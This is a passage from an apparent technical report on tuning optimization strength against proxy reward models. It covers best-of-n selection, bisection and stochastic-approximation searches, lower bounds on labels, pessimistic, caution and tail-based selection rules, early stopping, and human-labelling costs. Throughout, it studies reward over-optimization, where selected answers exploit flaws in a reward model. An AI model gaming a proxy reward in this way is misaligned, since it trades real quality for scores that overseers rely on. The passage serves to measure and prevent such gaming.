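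The second experiment used grade-school math problems, 200 for calibration and 1,119 for testing. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers per question, and all four scored them. When SLOP took the highest-scoring answer, it beat the best ordinary best-of-n method by 3.4, 2.8 and 1.4 percentage points for three of the models and was 0.2 points worse for the strongest. These figures are averages over n from 20 to 200.

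Calibration was cheap because one reference solution per question was enough to check every answer to that question. Without reference solutions, people would have to judge up to 40,000 answers individually, at a cost of about $12,000. The concentrated density used in the previous calculations would reduce that number only if the ranking were fixed. Here the ranking changes with the weights, so the team doesn't know in advance which answers will rank highest.

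### Why the labels do not carry over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes which answers the model writes, so proxy rank alone no longer determines how likely an answer is. Suppose half the answers at the 99th percentile are excellent and half exploit a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-n returns both kinds equally often at any n. Training may make one kind far more common than the other, which would change the average quality at that rank, and the old Q would no longer apply.

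In principle, a team could weight each labelled answer by w = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. This fails when the two models differ a lot. The average of w² over the original model's answers equals the average of w over the trained model's answers, which is at least e^KL by Jensen's inequality, where KL is the divergence KL(π‖π₀). A label on a random answer from the original model is therefore worth at most e^(−KL) times as much as a label on an answer from the trained model.

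OpenAI reports that in its experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of around 10 before true quality began to fall. At that distance, a reused label is worth at most 1/22,000 of a direct one. A team using best-of-n can still find the relevant answers by generating and scoring enough candidates. After reinforcement learning, though, the most common answers may be ones the original model would almost never write, so even a very large labelled pool might not contain them.

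Reuse can still work between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run. The team needs the probability of each whole answer under both checkpoints, which it can calculate for its own models. If the KL divergence of the later checkpoint from the earlier one is 0.5, a label on an answer from the earlier checkpoint is worth at most 61% of a label on an answer from the later one. The true value may be much lower, because a few answers that are far more likely under the later checkpoint can dominate the estimate.

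## What each method costs in labels, and limits none can beat

The table lists how many labels each search method described so far needs in the invented example to keep the shortfall under one percentage point about 95% of the time. It also gives the factor by which each count grows if the team will accept a shortfall of only a tenth of a percentage point.

| Method | What labellers compare | What the team assumes | Labels in the example | Factor for a tenth of the shortfall | What the team has to tune | Batches |
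|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of six settings | Each setting with the original model | No peak is narrow enough to hide between settings | 11,000 to 20,000 | About 300 | Almost nothing | One |
| Reweighted labels | Answers at chosen proxy ranks with the original model's answers | The system uses best-of-n, and extra answers are cheap | 4,200 | 10 | Which ranks to label | One |
| Bisection | Two settings 1.6 apart | One symmetric peak | 400 to 1,300 | 10 | Spacing, labels per question | One per question |
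| Stochastic approximation | Two settings 0.8 apart | One symmetric peak of known curvature | 750 | 10 | Gain and spacing | About ten |
| Fitted parabola | Two settings with the original model | The curve is exactly a parabola | 1,540 | 10 | Which settings to label | One |
| Gaussian process | Two or more settings with the original model | A length scale and a typical height | 950 | At most about 100 | The prior | One or more |

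These counts can't be used to rank the methods, because they rest on different assumptions. The grid, the parabola and the Gaussian process used comparisons with a baseline, which need more labels, and the Gaussian process also had a prior that happened to suit the curve. Stochastic approximation might have needed as many as 2,500 labels if the team had not known the curvature.

The label counts also apply only to success on this curve, or on the same curve with its peak moved slightly. Guaranteeing success on every single-peaked curve requires far more labels. One version of bisection with such a guarantee needed 8,900 labels for its first question, compared with 165 without the guarantee.

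The number of labels needed grows fastest for the grid as the target shortfall shrinks. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about 316 times as many labels, because the grid needs √10 times as many settings, and each setting needs 100 times as many labels to detect differences a tenth as large.

### Two curves that labels barely distinguish

To find a limit that applies to every method, including ones nobody has invented, theorists construct two curves that call for different settings but produce nearly the same labels. Two shifted parabolas give only a weak limit, since they move apart away from their peaks and a team can collect its labels there. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a pair that stays close together everywhere. Scaled to the invented example, with x for the distance from d = 1.6, the two curves are

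f(x) = 0.628 − 0.05x² ± 0.05wx/(1 + x²/w²).

Each curve is the original parabola with a ripple of width w around 1.6. The peak moves up by 0.35w with the plus sign and down by the same amount with the minus sign. The ripple is gentle enough that, at every point, the curves bend between about 0.25 and 1.75 times as sharply as the original parabola.

The new peak is higher than the value at 1.6 by 0.0095w². A team that picks 1.6, or any setting on the wrong side of it, therefore loses at least that much. The most revealing comparison is between the settings at x = −w and x = w, and there the better setting wins with a probability of only 0.5 + 0.05w². Its margin is 5.3 times the loss at stake. If s is the largest shortfall the team accepts, a 95% chance of choosing the correct side takes

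1.645² × 0.25/(5.3s)² = 0.024/s² labels.

No method that uses a fixed number of comparisons between settings can use fewer labels on this pair. The next table compares this minimum with the number of labels required for the last bisection question, first with a spacing that shrinks with the target and then with a constant spacing of 1.6.

| Acceptable shortfall, in points | Minimum for smooth curves | Last question, shrinking spacing | Last question, parabola assumed |
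|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 420 | 130 |
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 42,000 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 million | 4.2 million | 13,000 |

The third column describes the example's curve and is not a guarantee for all smooth curves. Its figures are within a factor of two of the minimum, so a better algorithm could at most halve the number of labels. Knowing that the curve is a parabola reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 3 at one point, 32 at a tenth of a point and more than 300 at a hundredth.

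Shamir proves the general result for searches that measure quality with random noise. The best achievable shortfall after T measurements falls as 1/√T when the curve's curvature stays within fixed limits, and as 1/T when the curve is a parabola.

In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved the same 1/√T limit for noisy scores and noisy comparisons (votes), in problems with at least eight settings to tune. In their model, a comparison is correct with probability at least ½ + b·(gap)^(κ−1), where the gap is the difference in quality and b and κ are constants. The number of labels needed to reach a shortfall of s grows as s^(−2(κ−1)). At κ = 1, comparisons stay reliable however close the two settings are, and the shortfall can fall exponentially with the number of labels.

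Preference labels have κ = 2 because f is itself a preference rate, so the chance that a vote favors the better option exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to the gap. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) also gives κ = 2 whenever the chance of a preference varies smoothly with the gap.

Jamieson and colleagues built their proof from parabolas, for which Shamir found the faster rate of 1/T. Shamir explains that the two results do not conflict, because in the earlier proof the range of permitted settings shrinks as the number of measurements grows, so the search can never use settings far from the peak. A team that tests only settings close to the best one is in the same position.

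### What smoothness is worth

A variation on the ripple argument shows how further assumptions reduce the cost. Suppose a ripple has width w and height h. Its slope is about h/w, which moves the peak by a proportional distance, so the shortfall at stake is proportional to (h/w)². The number of labels needed to detect the ripple is proportional to 1/h². The most damaging ripples are narrow, but narrow ripples have large higher derivatives. The derivative of order β is about h/w^β, so if the team knows a limit on that derivative, h can be at most proportional to w^β. The shortfall is then proportional to w^(2β−2), and the number of labels grows as

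s^(−β/(β−1)).

*Exploiting Higher Order Smoothness in Derivative-free Optimization and Continuous Bandits* (Akhavan, Pontil and Tsybakov, 2020) credits this rate to a 1990 paper by Polyak and Tsybakov, and adds a lower bound showing how the rate depends on the curvature and the number of settings.

| What the team knows about the curve | Growth in labels | Factor for a tenth of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
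| Two bounded derivatives | s^(−2) | 100 |
| Three | s^(−1.5) | 32 |
| Four | s^(−1.33) | 22 |
| Ten | s^(−1.11) | 13 |
| It is a parabola | s^(−1) | 10 |

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz method already achieves the factors of 100, 32 and 10, so a new algorithm that learns only from comparing settings could improve on it by a constant factor at most. For three derivatives, *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization under Strongly Convexity and Lipschitz Hessian* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant. The paper's algorithm uses a small share of its measurements to get near the optimum, where the curve is nearly a parabola, and the rest to refine the answer.

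Akhavan and colleagues show that when the peak's curvature is below a certain threshold, the shortfall can't shrink faster than 1/√T, however many derivatives the curve has. With three derivatives, the threshold falls only as T^(−1/6), so a peak with a tenth of the curvature needs a million times as many labels before the faster rate applies.

Reweighted labels avoid these limits without assuming a shape. The lower bounds assume a label shows only how good the tested settings are. With best-of-n, a label on an answer of known proxy rank contributes to the estimate at every n and to an unbiased estimate of the curve's slope. As Jamieson and colleagues note, searches with noisy but unbiased slopes reach a shortfall of order 1/T on any curve that bends enough. This is why reweighted labels have a factor of 10 in the first table. In the example, they start from a higher label count than bisection,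 but a team that wants a very small shortfall and doesn't trust the curve to be symmetric would do better with them.

Shamir's bounds imply that tuning k settings together takes about k² times as many labels as tuning one, or about nine times as many for three settings. Under the stronger smoothness assumption of Yu, Wang and colleagues, the factor is k^1.5, or about five for three settings.

Finding a good setting can also take far fewer labels than measuring how good it is. Akhavan and colleagues note that even someone who knew the best setting could estimate its quality only with an error of order 1/√T. In the example, 750 labels can be enough to find a setting within a point of the best, but measuring that setting's preference rate to within one point either way takes 1.96² × 0.234/0.01², or about 9,000.

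### Why bisection seems to escape the limit

Frazier and colleagues found that bisection is almost as fast as stochastic approximation, which appears to contradict these bounds. Bisection's error in location is nearly T^(−1/2), but no search for the peak of a curve with two bounded derivatives can do better than T^(−1/4).

But their theorem is about finding the point where a response changes sign, and it requires labels to become more reliable at least in proportion to the distance from that point. In the example, comparisons between settings 2c apart meet this condition, because a label is correct with probability ½ + 0.2c × distance. On a lopsided curve, however, the team has to keep reducing c to get closer to the peak, so the factor 0.2c goes to zero and the theorem no longer applies.

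Stochastic approximation slows down on lopsided curves for the same reason. The two methods differ by a logarithmic factor, which comes from bisection's stopping test. When labellers' net preference is θ, that test takes about log(1/θ)/θ² labels, while a test with a fixed sample size for a known θ takes a number proportional to 1/θ².

Shamir suspected that searches resembling noisy binary search could not beat 1/√T even on parabolas, because nobody can estimate a noisy average faster than that. The concern is justified if the compared settings move closer together during the search, because their difference in value then shrinks in proportion to s. If the spacing stays constant on a parabola, the difference shrinks only in proportion to √s, so the last comparison needs labels in proportion to 1/s.

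Frazier and colleagues caution that their result does not show which of the two algorithms is better in searches of realistic length, so a team can't use these rates to choose between them. They say bisection has the advantage of fewer parameters to tune, but leave open whether it can work with more than one setting.

### Naming the exact best setting

Many teams choose from a short list, such as saved checkpoints. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, in which each option, or arm, gives noisy results and the aim is to identify the best one. *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits* (Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where quality rises along the list to one peak and then falls. It examines how many samples a method needs on average if it must identify the best option with a chosen confidence on every such list.

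As the required confidence approaches certainty, the number of labels needed depends only on the best setting and its immediate neighbours. When there is only one peak, a setting that beats both neighbours must beat all the others. The ideal method would therefore use almost no labels elsewhere.

In the six-setting grid, the best setting is 1.6, and its neighbours, 1.2 and 2.0, are each 0.8 points worse. For two equal gaps Δ and normal noise with variance σ², the ideal split gives 41% of the labels to the best setting and 29% to each neighbour. With baseline comparisons, the lower bound at 95% confidence is then

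(11.7 × 0.235/0.008²) × log(1/(2.4 × 0.05)) ≈ 91,000 labels.

Direct comparisons would require fewer labels. If the team knew that the gaps were about 0.8 points, it could compare 1.6 with its two neighbours using 15,000 labels each, or 30,000 in all, with a 2.5% risk of error in each comparison. Either way, most of the labels go toward avoiding a mistake that would lose only 0.8 points.

There is also a limit to how many labels a method can save by ignoring distant settings. Poiani and colleagues consider lists in which every option is equally good except one, which is better by Δ. Each list has a single peak, but sampling the poorer options doesn't indicate where it is. On at least one such list, any method needs a number of samples proportional to K/Δ², where K is the number of options, so doubling the number of checkpoints can double the number of labels needed. Such a spike is more plausible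 among the checkpoints of a training run than among values of n.

Teams usually have a fixed budget and can't keep labelling until they reach a chosen confidence. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one, which increases the labels needed by logarithmic factors. The paper lists single-peaked bandits among the applications. The procedure divides the budget into equal stages, requires very high confidence in the first stage and less in each later one, and accepts the answer from the first stage that finishes. For example, 16,000 labels and a minimum useful run of 1,000 would give four stages of 4,000 labels, with permitted error rates of 0.03%, 1.8%, 14% and 37%.

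On the six-setting grid, this budget would probably not produce an answer. Even if a stage spent all its labels on the three best settings in the ideal proportions, the standard error of the difference between the best setting and a neighbour would be about 1.9 points, more than twice the gap. If every stage runs out of labels, the procedure returns an arbitrary setting. A team would have to change that rule to return the setting with the best results so far.

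### Searches and stopping rules for reward models

Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, combined several reward models in training and looked for each one's proxy point, the score beyond which it stops being a useful guide. These points depend on how strongly the reward models are correlated, so a team can't find each one separately. They used constrained reinforcement learning to keep each score from passing its proxy point, and developed a gradient-free search that looks for the points during a single training run. They measured true quality with automatic metrics, so the search needed no human labels.

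Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose a simpler rule for training runs on shared computers. The system evaluates each run at regular intervals, stops it after two consecutive declines in the score, and keeps the best checkpoint. They tested the rule only in simulation. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, the score peaked 55 to 75% of the way through and then fell, while in the rest it kept improving.

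With an evaluation after every 15% of a run, the rule caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all the declining runs but also stopped about 65% of the healthy ones. A rule based on when the training loss levels off caught only 38% of the declining runs, because the loss levels off in healthy runs too.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the noise in the evaluation score. The second column of the table converts that noise into the number of human labels needed, assuming the score is a preference rate near 50%, for which a standard error of σ requires 0.25/σ² labels.

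| Standard error of each evaluation, in points | Equivalent labels per evaluation | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 280 | 98% | 3% |
| 5 | 100 | 89% | 7% |
| 8 | 39 | 77% | 12% |
| 12 | 17 | 70% | 14% |

A hundred labels per evaluation, or 600 for a run with six evaluations, would therefore be enough for a fairly reliable alarm. But the simulated declines were large, between 10 and 30 points, whereas quality in the invented example falls by only 3.2 points between the peak and the end of the range.

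On such a flat curve, noise alone triggers the rule. Three independent measurements of the same quality can come in six equally likely orders, one of which is two consecutive declines. Over six evaluations, the chance of at least one such sequence is 52%. Over 30 evaluations, as many as Yang and colleagues made in their 600-step runs, it is more than 99%. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% at the usual interval. But a team that evaluated more often with the same noisy labels could lose that advantage to false alarms.

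Requiring more declines makes false alarms rarer but can mean the rule rarely stops a job. When Zhang and colleagues required four declines instead of two, the rule stopped 2 of 200 jobs instead of 93, because few evaluations remained after the peak. They suggest thresholds that account for each score's uncertainty. A team could also have labellers compare the latest checkpoint directly with the best earlier one. For a 3.2-point decline, the team would need about 660 labels for a 95% chance that the majority prefers the better checkpoint, more than the 600 used for all six evaluations at 100 labels each.

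## Choosing the strength with few or no new labels

The lower bounds in the previous section apply to searches that use labels to test settings. A team can instead try to infer the right strength from something it already has, such as the number of comparisons used to train its reward model or the proxy rewards themselves. Each method replaces labels with an assumption about the proxy's errors and leaves at least one parameter for the team to set.

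### A KL budget from the amount of training data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate stronger optimization. Aouad and colleagues derived their √(log M) law, in which M is the number of training comparisons, from a simple selection problem. Every possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The system has to choose a relevant answer using M earlier comparisons between pairs of answers, and its choices may differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of at most K. Whatever method it uses, its average gain in quality is at most

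σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality. In this problem the original model's choices don't depend on quality, so the quality of its answers is normally distributed. For any t > 0, a shift of K in KL divergence can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the system picks the highest of the 2pM relevant answers, and the highest of m normal values exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

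A system can get close to this limit by using all its comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) answers. This gives a complete ranking of those answers, and when K and M are large, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2. The growth rate is the same with noisy labels, because each answer appears in many comparisons and its share of wins becomes a reliable score.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues had their 70-billion-parameter judge label 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 chatbot prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

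| Formula for the peak (smallest proxy, noiseless labels) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

For this proxy, the top two formulas fitted too similarly across the ten training-set sizes to tell which was better. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted marginally better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better. The judge's scores were skewed rather than normal on the four prompts the researchers examined, so the law may hold more widely than its derivation suggests.

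Under this law, the gain grows slowly as the number of comparisons increases. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 11%. In the invented example, those 270,000 extra comparisons would add 1.4 percentage points.

Aouad and colleagues also conclude that K should grow like log(pM). A smaller K wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimization. But p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and a team can't look it up. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 if p is 1 and 8.7 if p is 1%. Their construction for approaching the limit uses only log(p√(2M)), which is 6.7 if p is 1 and 2.0 if p is 1%. For best-of-n, these four values of K correspond, in order, to n of about 1.6 million, 16,000, 2,100 and 20.

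A deeper difficulty is that the selection problem may have no hacking threshold. In the construction, the proxy reward is an answer's expected quality given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder can't lower expected quality, and the gain levels off. Real proxies have errors that the model leaves out, and these errors determine where quality starts to fall. The experiment tested how high each peak is, but the researchers located the peaks using the true scores, so it doesn't show whether the formula for K would have found them.

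Labels can supply the missing constant. Suppose the team in the invented example trained its reward model on 30,000 comparisons and now retrains it on 300,000. The old peak was at K = 2.56, or n = 34. If the best K is proportional to log M, it rises to 3.13, or n ≈ 61. If it equals log(pM) plus a constant, it rises by log 10 to 4.86, or n ≈ 350. These correspond to d = 1.77 and d = 2.20. If the curvature stays the same, choosing the wrong one loses just under a percentage point, and choosing a d halfway between them loses at most a quarter of a point. One careful search could therefore be enough for several versions of a reward model, provided that one of these formulas is roughly right.

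### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

Pessimistic methods instead change how the system selects answers, so that a large n does less harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin by analysing what goes wrong in ordinary best-of-n. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the original model's answers. Let C measure how much more often an ideal system would give its answers than the original model does. For one prompt, ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal system by at most

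C/n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because selection favours answers that the proxy overrates. The two balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), but a team usually knows neither C nor ε.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, multiplies each answer's original probability by

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

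where r is the proxy reward and c is a cut-off that makes the weights average 1. In practice the system estimates c from n sampled answers. It then goes through the answers, accepts each with probability proportional to w, and returns the first one it accepts.

For example, suppose five answers have proxy rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With β = 0.25 the cut-off is ⅓. The system never returns the two lowest answers, and it returns the other three with probabilities of 13%, 33% and 53%. With β = 0.05 it always returns the top answer, as best-of-5 does.

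The pessimistic rule helps because it limits w. The proxy's average error on selected answers is the average of w × error over the original model's answers, which is at most ε times the square root of the average w². Under best-of-n, the average w² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the possible error keeps growing with n. The pessimistic rule keeps w from exceeding the highest possible value of (r − c)/β, so once n is large enough, drawing more answers can't push true quality below a fixed level.

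That level depends on β. In theory, the best β is about ε/√C, which depends on the same two unknowns. The team can now make n as large as its budget allows, but β now sets how hard the system optimizes.

Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-n at n = 8,192 on problems with known answers. The table gives the results for one 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, with the smallest and largest of four reward models.

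| Problems | Reward model | Change in accuracy, best-of-8,192 | Change in accuracy, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | +4% |
| Competition maths | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −20% | +10% |
| Grade-school maths | ARMO, 8 billion parameters | +64% | +53% |
| Competition maths | ARMO, 8 billion parameters | +102% | +91% |

The changes are relative to the original model's accuracy, and the last difference is within the margin of error. Pessimism prevented the damage from the smaller reward model but reduced the gain from the larger one. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers reported the best β and did not tune n. They found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. They note in their appendix that β typically still has to be tuned to avoid over-optimization entirely.

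In a later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether a team that measures quality by preferences should use inference-time pessimism. As in the invented example, they define quality as the rate at which a selected answer beats one from the original model. They measure the proxy's error by how often it misranks two ordinary answers. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal, and inference-time pessimism can be arbitrarily worse than a rule they propose.

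Part of the problem is that the right β depends on the scale of the proxy reward. Multiplying every proxy reward by ten leaves best-of-n unchanged, but under the pessimistic rule it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A β that works for one reward model may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another.

In this analysis, best-of-n can still over-optimize at large n. Sriraman and Block's own rule penalizes selection that makes answers much more likely than they were under the original model. If selection could instead make an answer at most L times as likely, the method that maximized proxy reward would pick at random from the top 1/L of the ranking. Its quality wouldn't decline as n grew, but the team would have to tune L.

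### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Inference-time pessimism limits every high-scoring answer in the same way, whether or not the proxy is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the doubtful answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers from the original model. This needs prompts but no labels. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, and the system picks the answer with the highest

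proxy reward − λ × (prediction error).

The researchers tested this method, which they call caution, with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the same OASST reward model. They trained the network only on grade-school maths.

| Problems | Selection by | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | Proxy reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Prediction error | 81.3% | 80.3% |
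| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Competition maths | Proxy reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Prediction error | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | Proxy reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Prediction error | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Combining the two scores worked best on the grade-school problems. On the harder sets, ignoring the proxy reward and choosing the most familiar answer worked better. The right λ therefore depends on how reliable the proxy is on the task, which a team can't know without some measure of true quality.

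However, a rough choice may be enough. On grade-school problems, the researchers varied the weight on prediction error from 0, which leaves it out, to 1, which leaves out the proxy reward. At n = 512, accuracy was between 79.8% and 81.0% for weights from 0.6 to 1, but 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, barely better than ordinary best-of-n.

The method assumes that unfamiliar answers are the ones the proxy overrates. An exploit that the original model already produces often would escape the penalty because it looks familiar, while an unusually good answer might be penalized. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty correctly demoted a wrong answer with a high proxy reward, but probably because the answer ignored the required format. Larger networks predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, perhaps because they also predicted well on unfamiliar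 ones. A team would need outcome data to discover that a larger network was selecting worse answers.

### Reading only the proxy scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses even less information. It sets the level of caution for each prompt based on the distribution of that prompt's highest proxy rewards.

1. The system draws n answers and rescales their proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
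2. It takes the k highest rewards and measures each one's gap to 1. It divides the gap of the next reward down by each of these k gaps and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The result, κ, is known as the Hill estimate.
3. It sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant.
4. It picks an answer with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)r/τ]^(1/(α − 1)), where τ is another constant.

Suppose the two highest rewards are 0.95 and 0.90 and the next is 0.80. Their gaps from 1 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, so κ is the average of log 4 and log 2, or 1.04. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.91. As α approaches 1, the rule becomes soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weights increase linearly with the reward, as they do above the cut-off in inference-time pessimism. With τ = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 is 148 times as likely as one with a reward of 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 1.8 times as likely when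 α is 2.

Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. Earlier, the term referred to rare, extreme errors. Their analysis of an upper bound on the loss in quality favours caution when κ is large and strong selection when it is small. They tested the method with three language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and on everyday instructions with a model as the judge. With n up to 1,024, the method reached higher peak performance than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline seen with ordinary best-of-n.

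These results show that the defaults can work, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether they suit a particular proxy. Two proxies can have identical score distributions even if one gives its highest scores to the best answers and the other gives them to the worst. Best-of-Tails treats both the same way, although the first needs a large n and the second needs n = 1. The labelled audit of Gui and colleagues can distinguish them because it measures how quality varies with rank.

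The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring each score's distance from 1 keeps the answers in the same order, so true quality at each n doesn't change, but κ doubles. In their main tests, Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts. This needs no labels, but it puts half the prompts above α = 1.5 and half below, regardless of how good the reward model is. They acknowledge that κ₀ and k need validation, and that κ can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers and misleading when the scores form several clusters. The overall strength also depends on τ.

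### Stopping at an assumed error bound

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy from a bound on how far it can differ from the true reward. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by a vector of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting less. The agent's total reward is the dot product of this vector with a vector of rewards. The proxy and the true reward each have their own reward vector, and the rule assumes that the angle between the two is at most θ.

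Suppose training moves the behaviour in a direction at an angle φ to the proxy. The proxy reward then rises in proportion to cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case, the true reward points a further θ away, so it starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward's rate of increase drops below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. This threshold is 17% of the greatest rate when θ = 10° and 50% when θ = 30°.

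The researchers tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, where they had created both reward functions. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Losing the same share of the 12.8-point gain in the invented example would mean losing 1.3 to 5.6 points, while two bisection questions with 400 labels in total kept the loss under a point.

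If the real angle is larger than the chosen θ, the rule may protect no better than ordinary training, but if the team picks a large θ to be safe, training stops too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, which requires labels. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the vector would need an entry for every possible next token after every possible text. Sampling could approximate the distances, but they warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

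### Which methods save labels

| Method | What it uses in place of a search | What the team still has to set | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget from training data | Number of training comparisons | A constant that depends on the proxy and the task | Puts the strength too low or too high |
| Inference-time pessimism | Limit on how much likelier an answer can become | β | Allows over-optimization or gives up gains |
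| Caution | How familiar an answer is | λ and the network's design | Leaves the decline in place or ignores a useful proxy |
| Best-of-Tails | Shape of the highest proxy scores | κ₀, k and τ | Applies caution to the wrong prompts |
| Early stopping | Assumed bound on the proxy's error | θ | Removes the protection or stops too soon |

Replacing n with another parameter saves labels only if true quality is less sensitive to that parameter, or if one value works for several systems. For Caution, there is some evidence of lower sensitivity on grade-school maths, where any weight from 0.6 to 1 kept accuracy within 1.2 points at n = 512. With the KL budget, one search may be enough to set the constant for later reward models as well. Inference-time pessimism saves labels on choosing n but needs them to choose β, which is not guaranteed to be easier to tune.

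Best-of-Tails and early stopping can run without labels only because the team has assumed a value for κ₀ or θ, which sets how far to trust the proxy. Both methods mostly shift the need for labels to choosing that value.

Checking a default takes fewer labels than searching for the best setting if the expected benefit is large. On grade-school maths at n = 512, caution raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power takes about 300 graded answers from each system. Detecting a one-point difference would take tens of thousands of answers, but a team that could accept a one-point loss wouldn't need to run the check.

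## Label budgets for systems in use

A company that runs an AI system has to set its optimization strength many times, because different kinds of task can have different peaks and any update can move them. Suppose it handles 20 kinds of task, updates the system every month, and spends 400 labels on each kind at each update, as in the two-question bisection plan. In a year it needs

400 × 20 × 12 = 96,000 labels.

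These labels cover 240 separate searches a year. If each search has a 5% risk of missing its target, about 12 will miss it, and the company won't know which. Keeping the risk to 5% can take more than 400 labels per search. With the peak at 1.4, it took about 1,300, which would raise the yearly total to 312,000.

### What a year of labels costs

The price depends on who judges and how long each judgement takes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that people took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Professional work takes much longer to judge. In *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models' work with that of experienced professionals, experts needed more than an hour per comparison on average. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts the figure at 109 minutes.

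Hourly rates vary just as widely. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, recommends that its customers pay them at least $12 an hour (*What is your pricing?*). Companies pay a 42.857% fee on top, for a total of $17.14. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 on December 5, 2026, for people who train and grade AI systems. Mercor, which hires professionals for this work, claims an average of $86, according to Fortune (2026), and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered attorneys $400.

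| Judges | Hourly rate | Minutes per label | Cost per label | Cost of 96,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters, with Prolific's fee | $17.14 | 7 | $2.00 | $192,000 |
| AI trainers at the median advertised rate | $50 | 7 | $5.82 | $559,000 |
| Professionals at Mercor's average | $86 | 7 | $10.01 | $961,000 |
| Professionals at Mercor's average | $86 | 109 | $156 | $15 million |
| Attorneys at the advertised rate | $400 | 109 | $727 | $70 million |

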